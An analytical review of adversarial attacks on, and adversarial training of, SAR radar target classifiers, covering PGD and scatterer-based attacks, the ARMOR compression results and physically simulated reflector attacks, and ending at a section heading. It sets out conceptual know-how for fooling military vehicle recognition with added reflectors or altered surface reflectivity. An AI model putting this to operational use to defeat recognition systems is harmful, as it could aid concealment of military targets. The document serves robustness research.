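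A pixel attack can also produce patterns that an echo normally wouldn't. MSTAR's pixels are about 0.2 m apart, closer than its one-foot resolution, so a real reflector's echo spills into neighbouring pixels, whereas PGD can brighten one pixel and darken the next. Training against pixel changes therefore prepares a network for many images that no target could cause. It may still leave the network vulnerable to a few bright false reflectors, which exceed the perturbation budget at only a handful of pixels. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) bases its attack on such reflectors.

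### Early experiments, 2018 to 2020

Goodwin and colleagues used only simulated data. They generated 715 targets in four shapes (cylinders, cones, domed cylinders and hourglasses) and made 1,000 images of each, varying the viewpoint and the background noise. During training they added the loss on FGSM-altered signals to the ordinary loss.

They measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. It treats the classifier's decision boundaries as flat near the current image, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes. The score is the average size of the change divided by the size of the image, so a higher score means a more robust classifier.

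| Training | Accuracy | DeepFool score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6% | 0.0201 ± 0.0011 |
| With similarity loss | 92.1% | 0.0204 ± 0.0008 |
| Adversarial | 87.1% | 0.0213 ± 0.0011 |
| Adversarial, with similarity loss | 88.9% | 0.0224 ± 0.0026 |

The similarity loss trains the network to produce matching internal features for images of the same class with similar size and pose. Adversarial training alone raised the score by 6%, and combining it with the similarity loss raised the score by 11%. These gains are about as large as the reported spreads, so they are weak evidence of an improvement. All the networks remained fragile in absolute terms. Goodwin and colleagues converted their images to decibels and divided by 50, so if a typical pixel has a value of 0.5, a 2% change is about half a decibel.

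The effect may have been so small because ε, which the paper does not state, was too low. Another possible reason is that the training changed only the phase history, while the test changed pixels directly. All versions were least robust on the broadside view, from which a target often returns a single strong flash with little information about its shape.

In *Advanced techniques for robust SAR ATR*, Inkawhich, Davis and colleagues (2020) perturbed the finished images for MSTAR and the phase history for CVDome, a set of simulated radar returns from civilian vehicles. Majumder (2024), one of the paper's authors, describes this in the presentation *Adversarial ML Radar Literature* and gives FGSM and PGD as the methods for generating the perturbations.

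The main results of Inkawhich and colleagues concern accidental disturbances. Adversarial training raised accuracy by up to 10% in the harder tests, called extended operating conditions, and by as much as 40% in some cases with phase errors in the echoes. Such errors can occur when the radar's oscillator drifts or the aircraft shakes. A phase error that oscillates with an amplitude of 0.1 radian, or about 6°, adds a pair of ghost copies beside each reflector, each about 26 decibels weaker than the original. A network that has learned to ignore faint added patterns might well cope better with these ghosts. But the 10% and 40% gains are the best cases, and accuracy under phase errors is not what this field calls robust accuracy, since nobody chose the errors to fool the network.

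Majumder lists one other early paper in this line of work, *Adversarial training on SAR images* by Lewis, Cai and Bullard. It appeared at an SPIE conference on target recognition in April 2020, the same month as the paper by Inkawhich and colleagues.

### The ARMOR results

*ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe et al., 2026) is much easier to assess because it states the budget and attack settings and gives both accuracies for every model. It uses the training procedure described earlier, with ten PGD steps at ε = 8/255, and tests the models with a white-box attack that takes twenty PGD steps of the same size.

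They trained three networks. Attn-CNN is a small, recent design for SAR with an attention mechanism, which learns to weight some features more than others. AlexNet, from 2012, was a landmark in classifying photographs. Two-Stream, also designed for SAR, extracts local and global features in parallel. The parameter counts below are calculated from the file sizes, at four bytes per parameter.

| Network | Parameters | MSTAR clean | MSTAR robust | FUSAR-Ship clean | FUSAR-Ship robust |
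|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN | 0.5 million | 97.57% | 75.71% | 54.52% | 42.36% |
| AlexNet | 57 million | 92.29% | 75.42% | 44.96% | 39.04% |
| Two-Stream | 0.25 million | 94.76% | 83.79% | 52.05% | 41.81% |

On MSTAR, the attack reduces the number of correctly classified test chips, out of 2,425, by about 530 for Attn-CNN and about 266 for Two-Stream. Two-Stream is 2.8 points less accurate than Attn-CNN on clean chips but 8.1 points more accurate on attacked ones, so it makes fewer errors overall if more than about a quarter of the inputs are adversarial.

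The severity of the perturbation budget depends on whether pixel values represent magnitude or its square. Wickramasinghe and colleagues describe their inputs as intensity maps scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and in radar, intensity often means the square of the magnitude. If they mean that, a change of 0.031 is 15 decibels below the brightest possible pixel, compared with 30 decibels below on a magnitude scale. An attacker could then erase everything below the 15-decibel mark, including much of the background and probably the weaker parts of the vehicle. Keeping 84% accuracy under such an attack would be more impressive than doing so on a magnitude scale.

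The FUSAR-Ship figures are hard to interpret. This version of the dataset has five classes, with only 500 training chips against 4,006 test chips, and Wickramasinghe and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the difficulty of the data, including severe class imbalance. Imbalance also complicates robust accuracy, because attacks could not change the predictions of a classifier that always chose the most common class, and its robust accuracy would equal that class's share of the test set. AlexNet's accuracy falls only 6 points under attack on FUSAR-Ship, which could reflect real robustness or a tendency to default to the common classes. The largest class's share of the test set, or the accuracy for each class, would help distinguish the two.

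### The price in clean accuracy and training time

*ARMOR* reports no results for the same networks without adversarial training, so neither the gain in robustness nor the loss of clean accuracy is known exactly. Since accuracy cannot exceed 100%, adversarial training could have lowered clean accuracy on MSTAR by at most 2.4 points for Attn-CNN, 5.2 for Two-Stream and 7.7 for AlexNet.

The true losses are probably smaller, because networks also differ in accuracy without adversarial training. *Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* (2025) reports MSTAR accuracies of 92.3% for a three-layer network from 2015 and 99.13% for A-ConvNet, a network designed for SAR, from 2016. AlexNet's 92.29% might therefore be due as much to its architecture as to adversarial training. Goodwin and colleagues trained one network both with and without adversarial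 training, and its clean accuracy was 2.5 points lower with it, though they used simulated shapes. *Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning for Robust SAR Target Recognition* also reports a loss of clean accuracy.

The usual explanation for differences between architectures is capacity. A robust classifier has to put each training chip and every permitted perturbation of it on the correct side of the decision boundary, which can require a more complicated boundary, and so a larger network, than classifying the chips alone. Wickramasinghe and colleagues say that adversarial training often needs wider or deeper networks for this reason, and Inkawhich and colleagues found that more complex networks gained more from adversarial training.

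In the *ARMOR* table, AlexNet has over 200 times as many parameters as Two-Stream but does worse on both measures, so a larger network does not always do better. Most of AlexNet's parameters are in its last, fully connected layers, where they add little ability to recognise local structure but make it easier to memorise the 2,747 training chips. Two-Stream may benefit from combining small details with features that cover a larger area, because a faint change in one place then has less influence on the result, but this is a guess. All three networks had the same training recipe, so some of the 8-point difference between Two-Stream and the others could come from how well the recipe suits each network. *ARMOR* also gives only one result for each network, with no spread over repeated runs.

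Even with the elevenfold increase, training time should not be a major obstacle, at least on MSTAR. Attn-CNN needs 585 million multiplications, each followed by an addition, to classify one chip, and a forward and backward pass together take about three times as many. Eleven such pairs of passes for each of the 2,747 training chips take about 53 trillion multiplications. Wickramasinghe and colleagues do not report training times, but the graphics processor they used for their speed comparisons could in theory do this work in a little over a second. Real training runs well below the theoretical speed, but even a few hundred passes through the training set should take hours at most.

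*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* first trains each network normally and then fine-tunes it with PGD examples. This common shortcut saves computation because the adversarial training starts from a network that already recognises the vehicles. The saving would matter more on larger datasets, or with an attack that has to run through the image formation at every step.

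### What compression costs

A robust network that needs a large computer has limited use on a small satellite. *ARMOR*'s main contribution is a way to shrink robust networks after training and run them on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits the user can configure.

The pruning algorithm removes whole channels, each of which computes one feature map in a layer. For every channel it estimates how much the loss would change without it:

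$$S=\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}\cdot z\right]\right|$$

Here z is the channel's output, and the average runs over a batch of images. The algorithm also estimates how much computation, delay or memory removing the channel would save. It removes the channel with the highest ratio of saving to importance and tests the remaining network with 20-step PGD on a small set of chips. It repeats this until robust accuracy has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value. Ten more epochs of adversarial training then recover some of the lost accuracy. Finally, quantisation replaces the 32-bit numbers in the main layers with 8-bit integers.

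The table gives robust accuracy at each stage for the versions pruned to reduce computation.

| Network and dataset | Original | Pruned | Pruned and quantised | Reduction in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-CNN, MSTAR | 75.71% | 74.06% | 73.77% | 3.6× |
| AlexNet, MSTAR | 75.42% | 73.94% | 73.11% | 18.3× |
| Two-Stream, MSTAR | 83.79% | 83.34% | 82.47% | 5.6× |
| Attn-CNN, FUSAR-Ship | 42.36% | 39.82% | 40.74% | 3.0× |
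| AlexNet, FUSAR-Ship | 39.04% | 38.92% | 38.99% | 12.8× |
| Two-Stream, FUSAR-Ship | 41.81% | 41.16% | 41.29% | 4.2× |

Compression lowers robust accuracy on MSTAR by 1.3 to 2.3 points and hardly changes clean accuracy. That is a small loss for a network a fraction of the size. AlexNet can shrink the most because it has the most redundant parameters.

When Wickramasinghe and colleagues pruned Attn-CNN for speed on MSTAR, one version reached 77.61% robust accuracy, higher than the original. Another, built for a smaller board that they consider comparable to space-grade hardware, fell to 70.76%. On that board it processes an image chip in 3.33 milliseconds, compared with 17.38 for the unpruned network. However, it lost 6.5% of the original's robust accuracy, more than the 5% tolerance. The pruning algorithm checks the tolerance on a small evaluation set before fine-tuning and quantisation,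 so the final model can exceed it. The better version's gain may come partly from ten epochs of adversarial training that the original did not receive. The two pruned versions differ by nearly seven points, so a loss of two points is a rough estimate.

Quantisation also complicates the robustness test, because rounding to integers masks the gradient. PGD must then use gradients from the unrounded network or approximate the rounding. The paper does not report which method was used, and a poor choice would make the quantised network look more robust than it is. On FUSAR-Ship, quantising the pruned Attn-CNN lowered clean accuracy from 54.22 to 52.75% but raised robust accuracy from 39.82 to 40.74%. The rise amounts to 37 chips and may be chance, but a slightly weakened attack would also produce such a rise.

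### How hard was the test?

The *ARMOR* test avoids the worst mistakes by computing new adversarial examples on each defended model, using the standard perturbation budget, and taking twice as many steps as the training attack.

Still, the test attack is nearly the same as the one used in training. Both start from the clean chip and climb the cross-entropy loss with the same step size and no restarts. A network might learn to resist this particular search but remain vulnerable to other small perturbations. PGD-trained image classifiers have generally held up under other attacks, though, and AutoAttack lowered the accuracy claimed for Madry's CIFAR-10 network by only three points. If Two-Stream lost the same three points, it would keep about 81% on MSTAR. But the size of the drop on radar images can't be inferred from a result on photographs, and *ARMOR* doesn't report how accuracy changes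 with ε or test a gradient-free attack, which might expose gradient masking.

*Analyzing the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep SAR Classification Models* comes closest to a broader test. It tests five networks, before and after PGD training, on MSTAR and the ship dataset OpenSARShip. The networks range from A-ConvNet, with 0.4 million parameters on MSTAR, to ResNet101, with 42.5 million. Three of the six white-box attacks are FGSM, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. The other three search for small changes in different ways and are more informative for networks trained on PGD.

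One of these is DeepFool. Another, the Carlini and Wagner attack, works with the network's raw scores. In its untargeted form it looks for the change δ that minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2+c\cdot\max(z_y-m,\,0)$$

where $z_y$ is the score of the true class, m is the highest score among the wrong classes, and c sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Because it compares raw scores, this attack can make progress where PGD's cross-entropy loss has saturated. It is slow, however, often taking thousands of iterations. The fast minimum-norm attack gets a similar result in fewer by keeping the change on a sphere around the original image, whose radius shrinks after a success and grows after a failure.

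The study found marked differences in robustness between the architectures, as did *ARMOR*. But the study's attacks all depend on gradients, so a defence that distorts the gradients could misdirect all six.

AutoAttack would fill that gap, but published AutoAttack results for adversarially trained SAR classifiers appear to be rare or nonexistent. Computing time can't be the reason. Even if every MSTAR test chip needed all 5,000 queries of Square Attack, the part of AutoAttack that uses the most, the total would be 12 million classifications. Attn-CNN could run these in under three minutes at the theoretical speed of the graphics processor used in the *ARMOR* comparisons, and in perhaps an hour in practice.

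### An attack said to survive six defences

*Optimal adversarial sample generation method in SAR ATR* (Su, Quan and colleagues, *Journal of Radars*, April 2026) reports an attack on MSTAR classifiers that remains effective under six defence strategies. If those strategies included sound adversarial training, the result would be strong evidence against the *ARMOR* figures.

Su and colleagues computed their attack on several substitute models at once, then transferred it to the target classifier. They divided the chips of each class almost equally between the attacker and the defender. A larger perturbation fools the classifier more often but is easier to notice, so they looked for a compromise. They measured visible change with LPIPS, which compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them, and then used an object detector, YOLOv10, to find the point at which the perturbation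 becomes detectable. They chose a perturbation factor of 0.031, about 8/255, which reduces the classifier's accuracy to 28.81%.

All six defences are confusingly named after attacks. FGSM and PGD are familiar. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps, MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM add momentum to keep the search moving in a steady direction, and VT (variance tuning) steadies the gradient with samples from around the current image. Su and colleagues' results suggest that they did not train a separate classifier on each attack's examples, as the names would imply. The following table combines their results for the six defences with a separate comparison of three object detectors.

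| Perturbation factor | Accuracy | LPIPS | Defence | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0310 | 28.81% | 0.407 | VT | YOLOv10 |
| 0.0315 | 27.41% | 0.416 | PGD | |
| 0.0330 | 25.19% | 0.431 | NI-FGSM | DETR |
| 0.0338 | 24.05% | 0.439 | MI-FGSM | |
| 0.0342 | 23.25% | 0.444 | I-FGSM | |
| 0.0369 | 19.90% | 0.469 | FGSM | |
| 0.0452 | 12.37% | 0.570 | | Faster R-CNN |

For every defence and detector, accuracy always falls and LPIPS always rises as the perturbation grows. Two of the defences have exactly the same values as a detector in all three columns. Six differently trained classifiers would be unlikely to produce this pattern. It looks as if the classifier stayed the same throughout and each defence only determined how large a perturbation could be before a detector flagged it. The detector may have been trained on examples of the named attack. If the classifier did stay the same, the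 six defences test whether the attack can escape detection, and the results do not show how an adversarially trained classifier would perform.

The comparison with *ARMOR* is also evidence against reading the row labelled PGD as a PGD-trained classifier. If that reading were right, a transferred attack would have cut the classifier's accuracy to 27%, while the three *ARMOR* networks kept at least 75% accuracy under a white-box attack with almost the same budget. Transferred attacks are normally weaker than white-box attacks, so such a large difference in the opposite direction would require a very poorly trained defence, a different pixel scale or a serious flaw in the *ARMOR* test.

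## Training against simulated radar scatterers

A PGD attack requires the ability to edit the finished image, but an opponent on the ground can change only the scene that the radar images. *Physics-Oriented Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Target Recognition* points out that a SAR image depends entirely on the equations that form it, whereas a photograph shows roughly what a person at the same spot would see. Several research groups have therefore replaced arbitrary pixel changes with simulated reflectors, and Peng and colleagues also trained a classifier on the resulting images.

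### Pixel patterns without an echo

In the simulation that Peng and colleagues built for MSTAR, only a small fraction of pixel patterns could come from a radar echo. The simulated radar records 85 frequencies at 85 viewing angles, which gives 7,225 complex samples. The processor surrounds these with zeros to produce a smoother image of 128 × 128, or 16,384, complex pixels. The 7,225 samples determine all 16,384 pixels, so the pixels cannot vary independently. Classifiers receive only the magnitudes, which allows a little more freedom because the phases can take any value, but PGD does not keep the image within even these looser limits.

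### The scattering centre model

An attack can stay within the possible echoes if it varies the reflectors and computes the pixels from them. The usual tool is the attributed scattering centre model, which adds shape to the sum over bright points given earlier. In the version that Peng and colleagues use, the echo of reflector i at frequency f and aspect angle φ is

$$E_i(f,\varphi)=A_i\left(\frac{jf}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha_i}\mathrm{sinc}\!\left[\frac{2\pi f}{c}L_i\sin(\varphi-\bar\varphi_i)\right]e^{-2\pi f\gamma_i\sin\varphi}\;e^{-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x_i\cos\varphi+y_i\sin\varphi)}$$

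Here j is the square root of −1, $f_c$ is the centre frequency and sinc u is (sin u)/u. The last factor is the phase due to the reflector's distance. The parameters have the following meanings.

| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | strength of the echo |
| x, y | position along and across the line of sight |
| α | change of strength with frequency, between −1 and 1 depending on shape |
| L | length, which is zero for a point-like reflector |
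| φ̄ | direction that a long reflector faces |
| γ | change of a point-like reflector's strength with aspect angle |

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf call a reflector localised if L is zero and distributed otherwise. α and L together distinguish the common shapes. For example, a sphere has α = 0 and L = 0, while a cylinder has α = 0.5 and L > 0. In *Interpretable attributed scattering center extracted via deep unfolding* (2024), A is a complex number, so each reflector also has its own phase. *Multi-Level Heterogeneous Knowledge Transfer Network on Forward Scattering Center Model* (2025) adds height as a third coordinate, because real targets are not flat.

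These parameters change a scatterer's strength only slightly within one MSTAR chip. The radar's band is narrow compared with its centre frequency, so even α = 1 changes the strength by only about 3% towards either end of the band. The aspect angle varies by less than 1.5° to either side, and within the limits that Peng and colleagues set, γ changes the strength by at most 5%. When they varied α in finished attacks, the success rate did not change.

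According to the formula, however, the echo of a one-metre edge falls to zero when the edge is turned 0.9° from perpendicular, so a long reflector produces a flash that appears in only a few neighbouring chips.

To turn the formula into an image, Peng and colleagues evaluate it at each of the 7,225 combinations of frequency and angle. These samples lie on arcs, so the program interpolates them onto a rectangular grid. It then applies the usual smoothing window, pads the data with zeros and takes an inverse Fourier transform. A point-like reflector becomes a small bright spot with faint side lobes. *Bistatic SAR ATR* (2011) models the spot's ideal shape as a sinc function in both directions.

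A bandwidth of 0.59 GHz makes the spot 0.25 m wide in range, and an aperture of 0.051 radian (2.9°) makes it 0.31 m wide in cross-range, before the window blurs it slightly. The same settings place the pixels 0.20 m apart in cross-range, as in the real chips, but only 0.17 m apart in range, so a simulated spot covers about a fifth more pixels in range than a real one would. The error is small, but a network trained on such spots might learn to recognise it.

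### The scatterer attack

The attack of Peng and colleagues is called SMGAA, for Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack. It raises the same loss as PGD but searches over reflectors instead of pixels:

$$\max_{\Theta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+I(\Theta)),\,y\big)$$

Θ contains seven parameters for each scatterer, and I(Θ) is the magnitude of the scatterers' simulated image. Three scatterers have 21 parameters, compared with 7,744 pixel values in the 88 × 88 patch that A-ConvNet receives. No scatterer may be brighter than the brightest point of the target.

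The search covers only a few parameters, but the loss rises and falls irregularly as a scatterer moves, so a single gradient search often gets stuck. SMGAA therefore runs many searches from random starting points and sometimes accepts a step that lowers the loss. Eight undefended networks misclassified an average of 53.7% of chips with one scatterer added, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three.

These images are less physically realistic than the formula suggests, because Peng and colleagues add the magnitude of the scatterers' image to the magnitude of the chip. They justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but linearity only lets them add the complex images, not the magnitudes. Where the vehicle and a new reflector each contribute a magnitude of 0.5, the true result can be anywhere from 0 to 1, depending on their relative phase, but SMGAA always uses 1. Its scatterers can therefore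 only brighten the image, whereas a real reflector can also darken pixels where its echo partly cancels the vehicle's. Since MSTAR's files contain the phases, a simulation could add the complex values instead.

### A small search for training and a large one for testing

To limit computation, Peng and colleagues trained A-ConvNet with a reduced search that places three scatterers and takes 20 steps from one random starting point. Their test takes up to 90 steps from each of 100 starting points, or up to 450 times as many steps per chip. They trained a second copy of the network on PGD examples with ε = 4/255. The table gives accuracy in percent.

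| Test | Undefended | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean chips | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD, ε = 4/255 | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on simulated scatterers raises accuracy under scatterer attacks by about 40 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The network still classifies only 46.3% of chips correctly when the attacker may add three scatterers. This may be partly because the training search was small and probably missed the worst scatterers on many chips. A larger search during training could raise accuracy under attack, but it would require more computation.

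Training against simulated scatterers also lowers the network's confidence in its errors. When three scatterers cause a misclassification, the undefended network gives the wrong class an average probability of 91.0%, while the scatterer-trained network gives it 80.7%. The lower figure is still too high for a simple confidence threshold to catch most of the errors.

The three-scatterer attack used in training already includes attacks with one or two scatterers, because a scatterer's strength may be zero. Peng and colleagues therefore overstate their good results against one and two scatterers when they describe them as generalisation to other attacks.

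The attack results come from 1,000 chips, 100 per class, that all eight undefended networks had classified correctly. The undefended network's clean accuracy equals its score on the whole test set, so this figure appears to come from more chips, including some harder ones. All three networks would probably be a little less accurate under attack on the whole test set. The differences of 30 to 70 points between the two defences are much too large to be explained by the choice of chips.

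### Robustness that does not carry over

Each defence works only against the kind of change used in its training. PGD training raises accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 86.5% but hardly affects accuracy under scatterers, which falls by 0.3 points with one scatterer and rises by 1.7 with two and 2.8 with three. With 1,000 chips, these differences are close to the margin of error.

The failure in the other direction is worse. The scatterer-trained network keeps only 13.4% accuracy under PGD, less than a third of what the undefended network keeps. A designer who tested this network only on scatterers would not notice that the training had made it much easier to fool with pixel changes.

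The sizes of the two attacks explain some of this. Three scatterers put 99% of their energy into about 96 pixels and change each by roughly 0.37, which is 23 times the PGD budget of 4/255. PGD can change all 7,744 pixels, but its total energy is less than a sixth of the scatterers'. PGD training therefore includes no examples with a strong new bright spot, and scatterer training includes none with a faint pattern spread over the whole chip.

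Different sizes explain why the protection doesn't carry over, but not why scatterer training makes PGD more damaging. The earlier linear classifier suggests a possible reason. Its 16,384 weights have an average absolute size of 0.01, and a pixel attack with ε = 8/255 shifts its score by 5.1. Suppose pixel-based training cuts this shift to 1.0 by keeping only 400 weights of size 0.08. Now add a scatterer that brightens 50 pixels by 0.4 each, and whose pixels all have weights of the same sign. It shifts the original score by 50 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.2 and the new score by 50 × 0.4 × 0.08 = 1.6, so training has made the classifier eight times more sensitive to the scatterer while making it five times less sensitive to the pixel attack.

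The reverse also holds. A classifier can limit the effect of a bright spot by spreading its decision over many faint cues, but this helps a pixel attack, which works best when it can change thousands of faint cues at once. This would fit the fall from 41.9 to 13.4%. PGD training left A-ConvNet about as vulnerable to scatterers as before, so the linear model exaggerates the effect in the other direction.

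The two kinds of robustness are also separate in networks without adversarial training. Peng and colleagues compared three scatterers with PGD at a budget of about 1.3/255 or 1.4/255, chosen to match the scatterers' average change per pixel. The table gives the percentage of chips that each attack caused the network to misclassify.

| Undefended network | PGD | Three scatterers |
|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 5.3 | 91.9 |
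| SqueezeNet | 12.9 | 92.3 |
| VGG11 | 17.2 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 29.0 | 85.3 |
| AlexNet | 66.1 | 93.0 |
| DenseNet121 | 99.6 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 100.0 | 74.8 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 100.0 | 88.8 |

The two attacks' overall success rates can't be compared, because matching their average change gives the scatterers far more energy, but the networks can still be compared with each other. Scatterers fool the four networks that best resist PGD on an average of 90% of chips, and the three that PGD fools almost completely on 82%. On these figures, choosing an architecture for its robustness to PGD would mean choosing one of those more vulnerable to scatterers.

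One remedy is to train on scatterers and PGD perturbations together, as some experiments with contrastive pretraining do. Scatterers tend to survive image filtering better than PGD perturbations do, so a filter can't be relied on to remove them.

### Was the test adaptive?

Adversarial training adds no filter or random step to the classifier, so an attack with full access to the trained weights is already adaptive if researchers compute it separately for each network. The PGD results suggest that Peng and colleagues did this, because examples transferred from the undefended network would be unlikely to have fooled the scatterer-trained network more often than the undefended one.

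The main remaining doubt is whether the scatterer search was large enough. The researchers chose 90 steps because, in a trial with 100 chips and 50 starting points, success against the undefended networks had levelled off by then. A defended network may be harder to search, and they do not report whether more starting points would lower the 46.3%.

Attacks that add a single scatterer can be tested nearly exhaustively, so a classifier's robustness to them can be established much more firmly. A search could try all 7,744 pixel positions with, say, 100 combinations of strength, length and orientation. A-ConvNet needs about 40 million operations per image, so testing one chip would take about 31 trillion operations, or a few seconds on a graphics processor. Such a test is impossible for pixel attacks, and also for attacks with three scatterers, because the number of combinations multiplies with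 each scatterer.

The brightness limit also matters because these classifiers receive chips scaled so that the brightest pixel is 1. A reflector brighter than the vehicle would therefore dim everything else in the chip. In a small trial on undefended networks, a slight increase in the limit made the attack much more effective. The defended networks were exposed only to scatterers within the original limit. Scaling chips by a fixed, calibrated value would prevent a single bright point from changing the rest of the image, although very bright values would then fall outside the training range.

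The 86.5% under PGD is weaker evidence. The attack ran for 20 steps from one random start, apparently with the same settings as in training. Its budget was half the 8/255 used in *ARMOR*, so the figure doesn't show that this network is more robust than the ones tested there.

### Scatterers confined to the target

SMGAA starts its searches on the vehicle and in its radar shadow, because both carry information about the vehicle's shape. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, object to using the shadow. Little radar energy reaches that area, so an object there would return only a weak echo. The shadow also moves as the radar's viewing direction changes, while an attached object travels with the vehicle.

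Their On-Target Scatterer Attack therefore rewards scatterers for staying on the vehicle. It maximises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x+I(\Theta)),\,y\big)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S(x_i,y_i)$$

where N is the number of scatterers and λ sets the weight of the position score S. The score has the same maximum value everywhere on the vehicle, so it does not favour one part over another, and it falls off steeply outside. If the search moves a scatterer off the vehicle, the slope of S pulls it back.

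Ye and colleagues tested the attack on nine classifiers with 100 MSTAR chips. It succeeded much more often than SMGAA, but they deleted any SMGAA scatterer that lay off the target before scoring the result. SMGAA's search did not include this constraint, so the comparison shows that a search should include it, not that on-target attacks are stronger than unrestricted ones. With the same limits on the other parameters, unrestricted attacks include every on-target attack, so the strongest on-target attack cannot be stronger than the strongest unrestricted one.

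Some of the scatterers that fooled the network of Peng and colleagues may have been impossible because they were in the shadow. If so, its accuracy against scatterers on the target would be higher than 46.3%. Training only on these might also work better, because the network would not have to learn to resist changes that cannot occur. Ye and colleagues did not train a defence, so both possibilities remain untested.

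*Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR* (2024) proposes detecting the scatterers instead. It uses Bayesian neural networks, which treat their weights as uncertain and so can estimate the uncertainty of each classification. The method flags chips with high uncertainty as suspicious. It detects over 80% of attacked chips with a false alarm rate under 20%, and a visual display can show a human analyst where up to 90% of the scatterers are.

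The false alarm rate would be a problem if attacks were rare. If 10 of 1,000 chips were attacked, a detector that performed exactly at those limits would flag 8 of them along with 198 ordinary chips. A fair test of the detector would need an adaptive attack that lowers the measured uncertainty while changing the predicted class.

### When the aspect angle changes

SMGAA and the On-Target Scatterer Attack both use new scatterers for every chip, which requires the attacker to know the exact viewing direction in advance. An attacker who physically changes the scene needs a single arrangement that works from every direction the radar might view it. *Interpretable attributed scattering center extracted via deep unfolding* notes that the scattering centre formula describes a reflector only over small angles around the centre of one aperture, so the formula is of limited help here.

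Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, call the scatterer methods "pseudo physics" because those methods start from a single still image. They instead use a three-dimensional computer model of a vehicle, divided into many small surfaces, and a ray tracer that follows radar waves as they bounce between the surfaces. Their attack changes how strongly the surfaces reflect, so that the vehicle stands out less from its surroundings.

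This third class of change removes bright spots instead of adding them as SMGAA does. The scatterer-trained network learned to tolerate extra bright spots, but that is no reason to expect it to tolerate missing ones.

The ray tracer cannot provide gradients, so Cui and colleagues estimate them by slightly changing a group of surfaces, simulating the images again and measuring how the loss changes. They optimised one set of surface properties for a T72 over views 10° apart, then tested it at every degree. Averaged over ten networks, the attack succeeded on 84.17% of views between 0 and 59° but only 48.00% of those between 120 and 179°. An average over all angles, or a test at a few favourable ones, would hide this difference.

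The results also varied with the vehicle. One network, ResNet50, had its accuracy fall to zero for the BRDM2 and to 17% for the T72, but stay at 81% for the ZSU23-4 and 100% for the BTR60. Each figure appears to be based on only 36 images.

All the training and test images in this study were simulated at a single elevation angle. The networks had reached 100% accuracy on clean test images, each of which was probably within about a degree of a training image. The simulator approximates radar scattering with reflection formulas from optics. *SAR-PATT* (2024), a later attack from the same university department, uses the same simulator. According to Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025) in *SAIPAS*, its need for data on the radar properties of materials is a practical weakness because such data are scarce.

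Lemeire and colleagues return to added reflectors but compute how each one's echo changes with the viewing direction. They then look for a single arrangement that raises the average loss over N views:

$$\max_{\Theta}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}L\big(f_\theta(x_n+I_n(\Theta)),\,y\big)$$

The arrangement Θ is the same in every term, but its image $I_n$ changes with the view. SMGAA solves a separate, much easier problem for each chip.

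When the attacker knew the viewing direction exactly, the attack fooled A-ConvNet on 99.2% of the chips that the network had classified correctly before the attack. Each attack in that test was tested only on the image used to design it. The rate was 69.1% when the attacker did not know the direction and 47.3% when the attacker knew it to within 45°. The 45° test used fewer reflectors, so its lower rate does not mean that knowing more made the attack weaker.

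Random arrangements with the same angular coverage fooled the network only 7.4% of the time. Random pixel noise is likewise less effective than a gradient attack. Training only on randomly placed reflectors, like training only on random noise, would therefore rarely expose the network to a damaging example.

These figures suggest that Peng and colleagues tested their defence against an attacker that was unrealistically strong in one respect, because it could choose new scatterers for every chip. A fixed arrangement under the same limits could do no more damage, so the defence's robust accuracy against one might be well above 46.3%. The two simulations differ too much to estimate the gap, and Lemeire and colleagues did not test any defence. To train against their attack, the designer would have to find one arrangement for many views of a vehicle at each step and then train on all those views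 together, which would take more computation than the 20-step search.

### Simulated reflectors and real echoes

None of these experiments used a measured image of a vehicle with an adversarial reflector. Peng, Ye, Lemeire and their colleagues used real MSTAR chips for the vehicles and simulated the reflectors, while Cui and colleagues simulated everything. Peng and colleagues left a real-world test to future work in 2022. As of the October 2026 revision of *SAIPAS*, Lemeire and colleagues knew of no attack on a SAR classifier that anyone had demonstrated with a real radar in flight.

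They also note that their simulation ignores waves that bounce between the vehicle and a reflector, and cases where the vehicle hides a reflector from the radar. Hidden reflectors would make the attack weaker than the simulation suggests, while the extra bounces could change the image in either direction. The simulation also leaves out surface roughness and deviations from the planned flight path. MSTAR's brightness scale is arbitrary, so the researchers had to choose how bright to make a reflector relative to the vehicle.

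Lemeire and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that the formulas they use for a single reflector closely match measurements of real reflectors. The interaction between a reflector and a vehicle has not been checked against measurements, and an adversarially trained classifier would need to handle that combination.

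## Contrastive pretraining with few labels and mixed attacks

Adversarial training normally needs a label for every chip, because the attack works by raising the loss on the true class. Labels are often harder to get than radar images, since someone has to establish which vehicle each image shows. Contrastive pretraining lets a network learn from unlabelled images first, and several researchers have added adversarial examples to that stage. On MSTAR, a 2021 method does this without labels, while a 2024 method uses labels and mixes pixel attacks with simulated scatterers.

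### Learning from unlabelled chips

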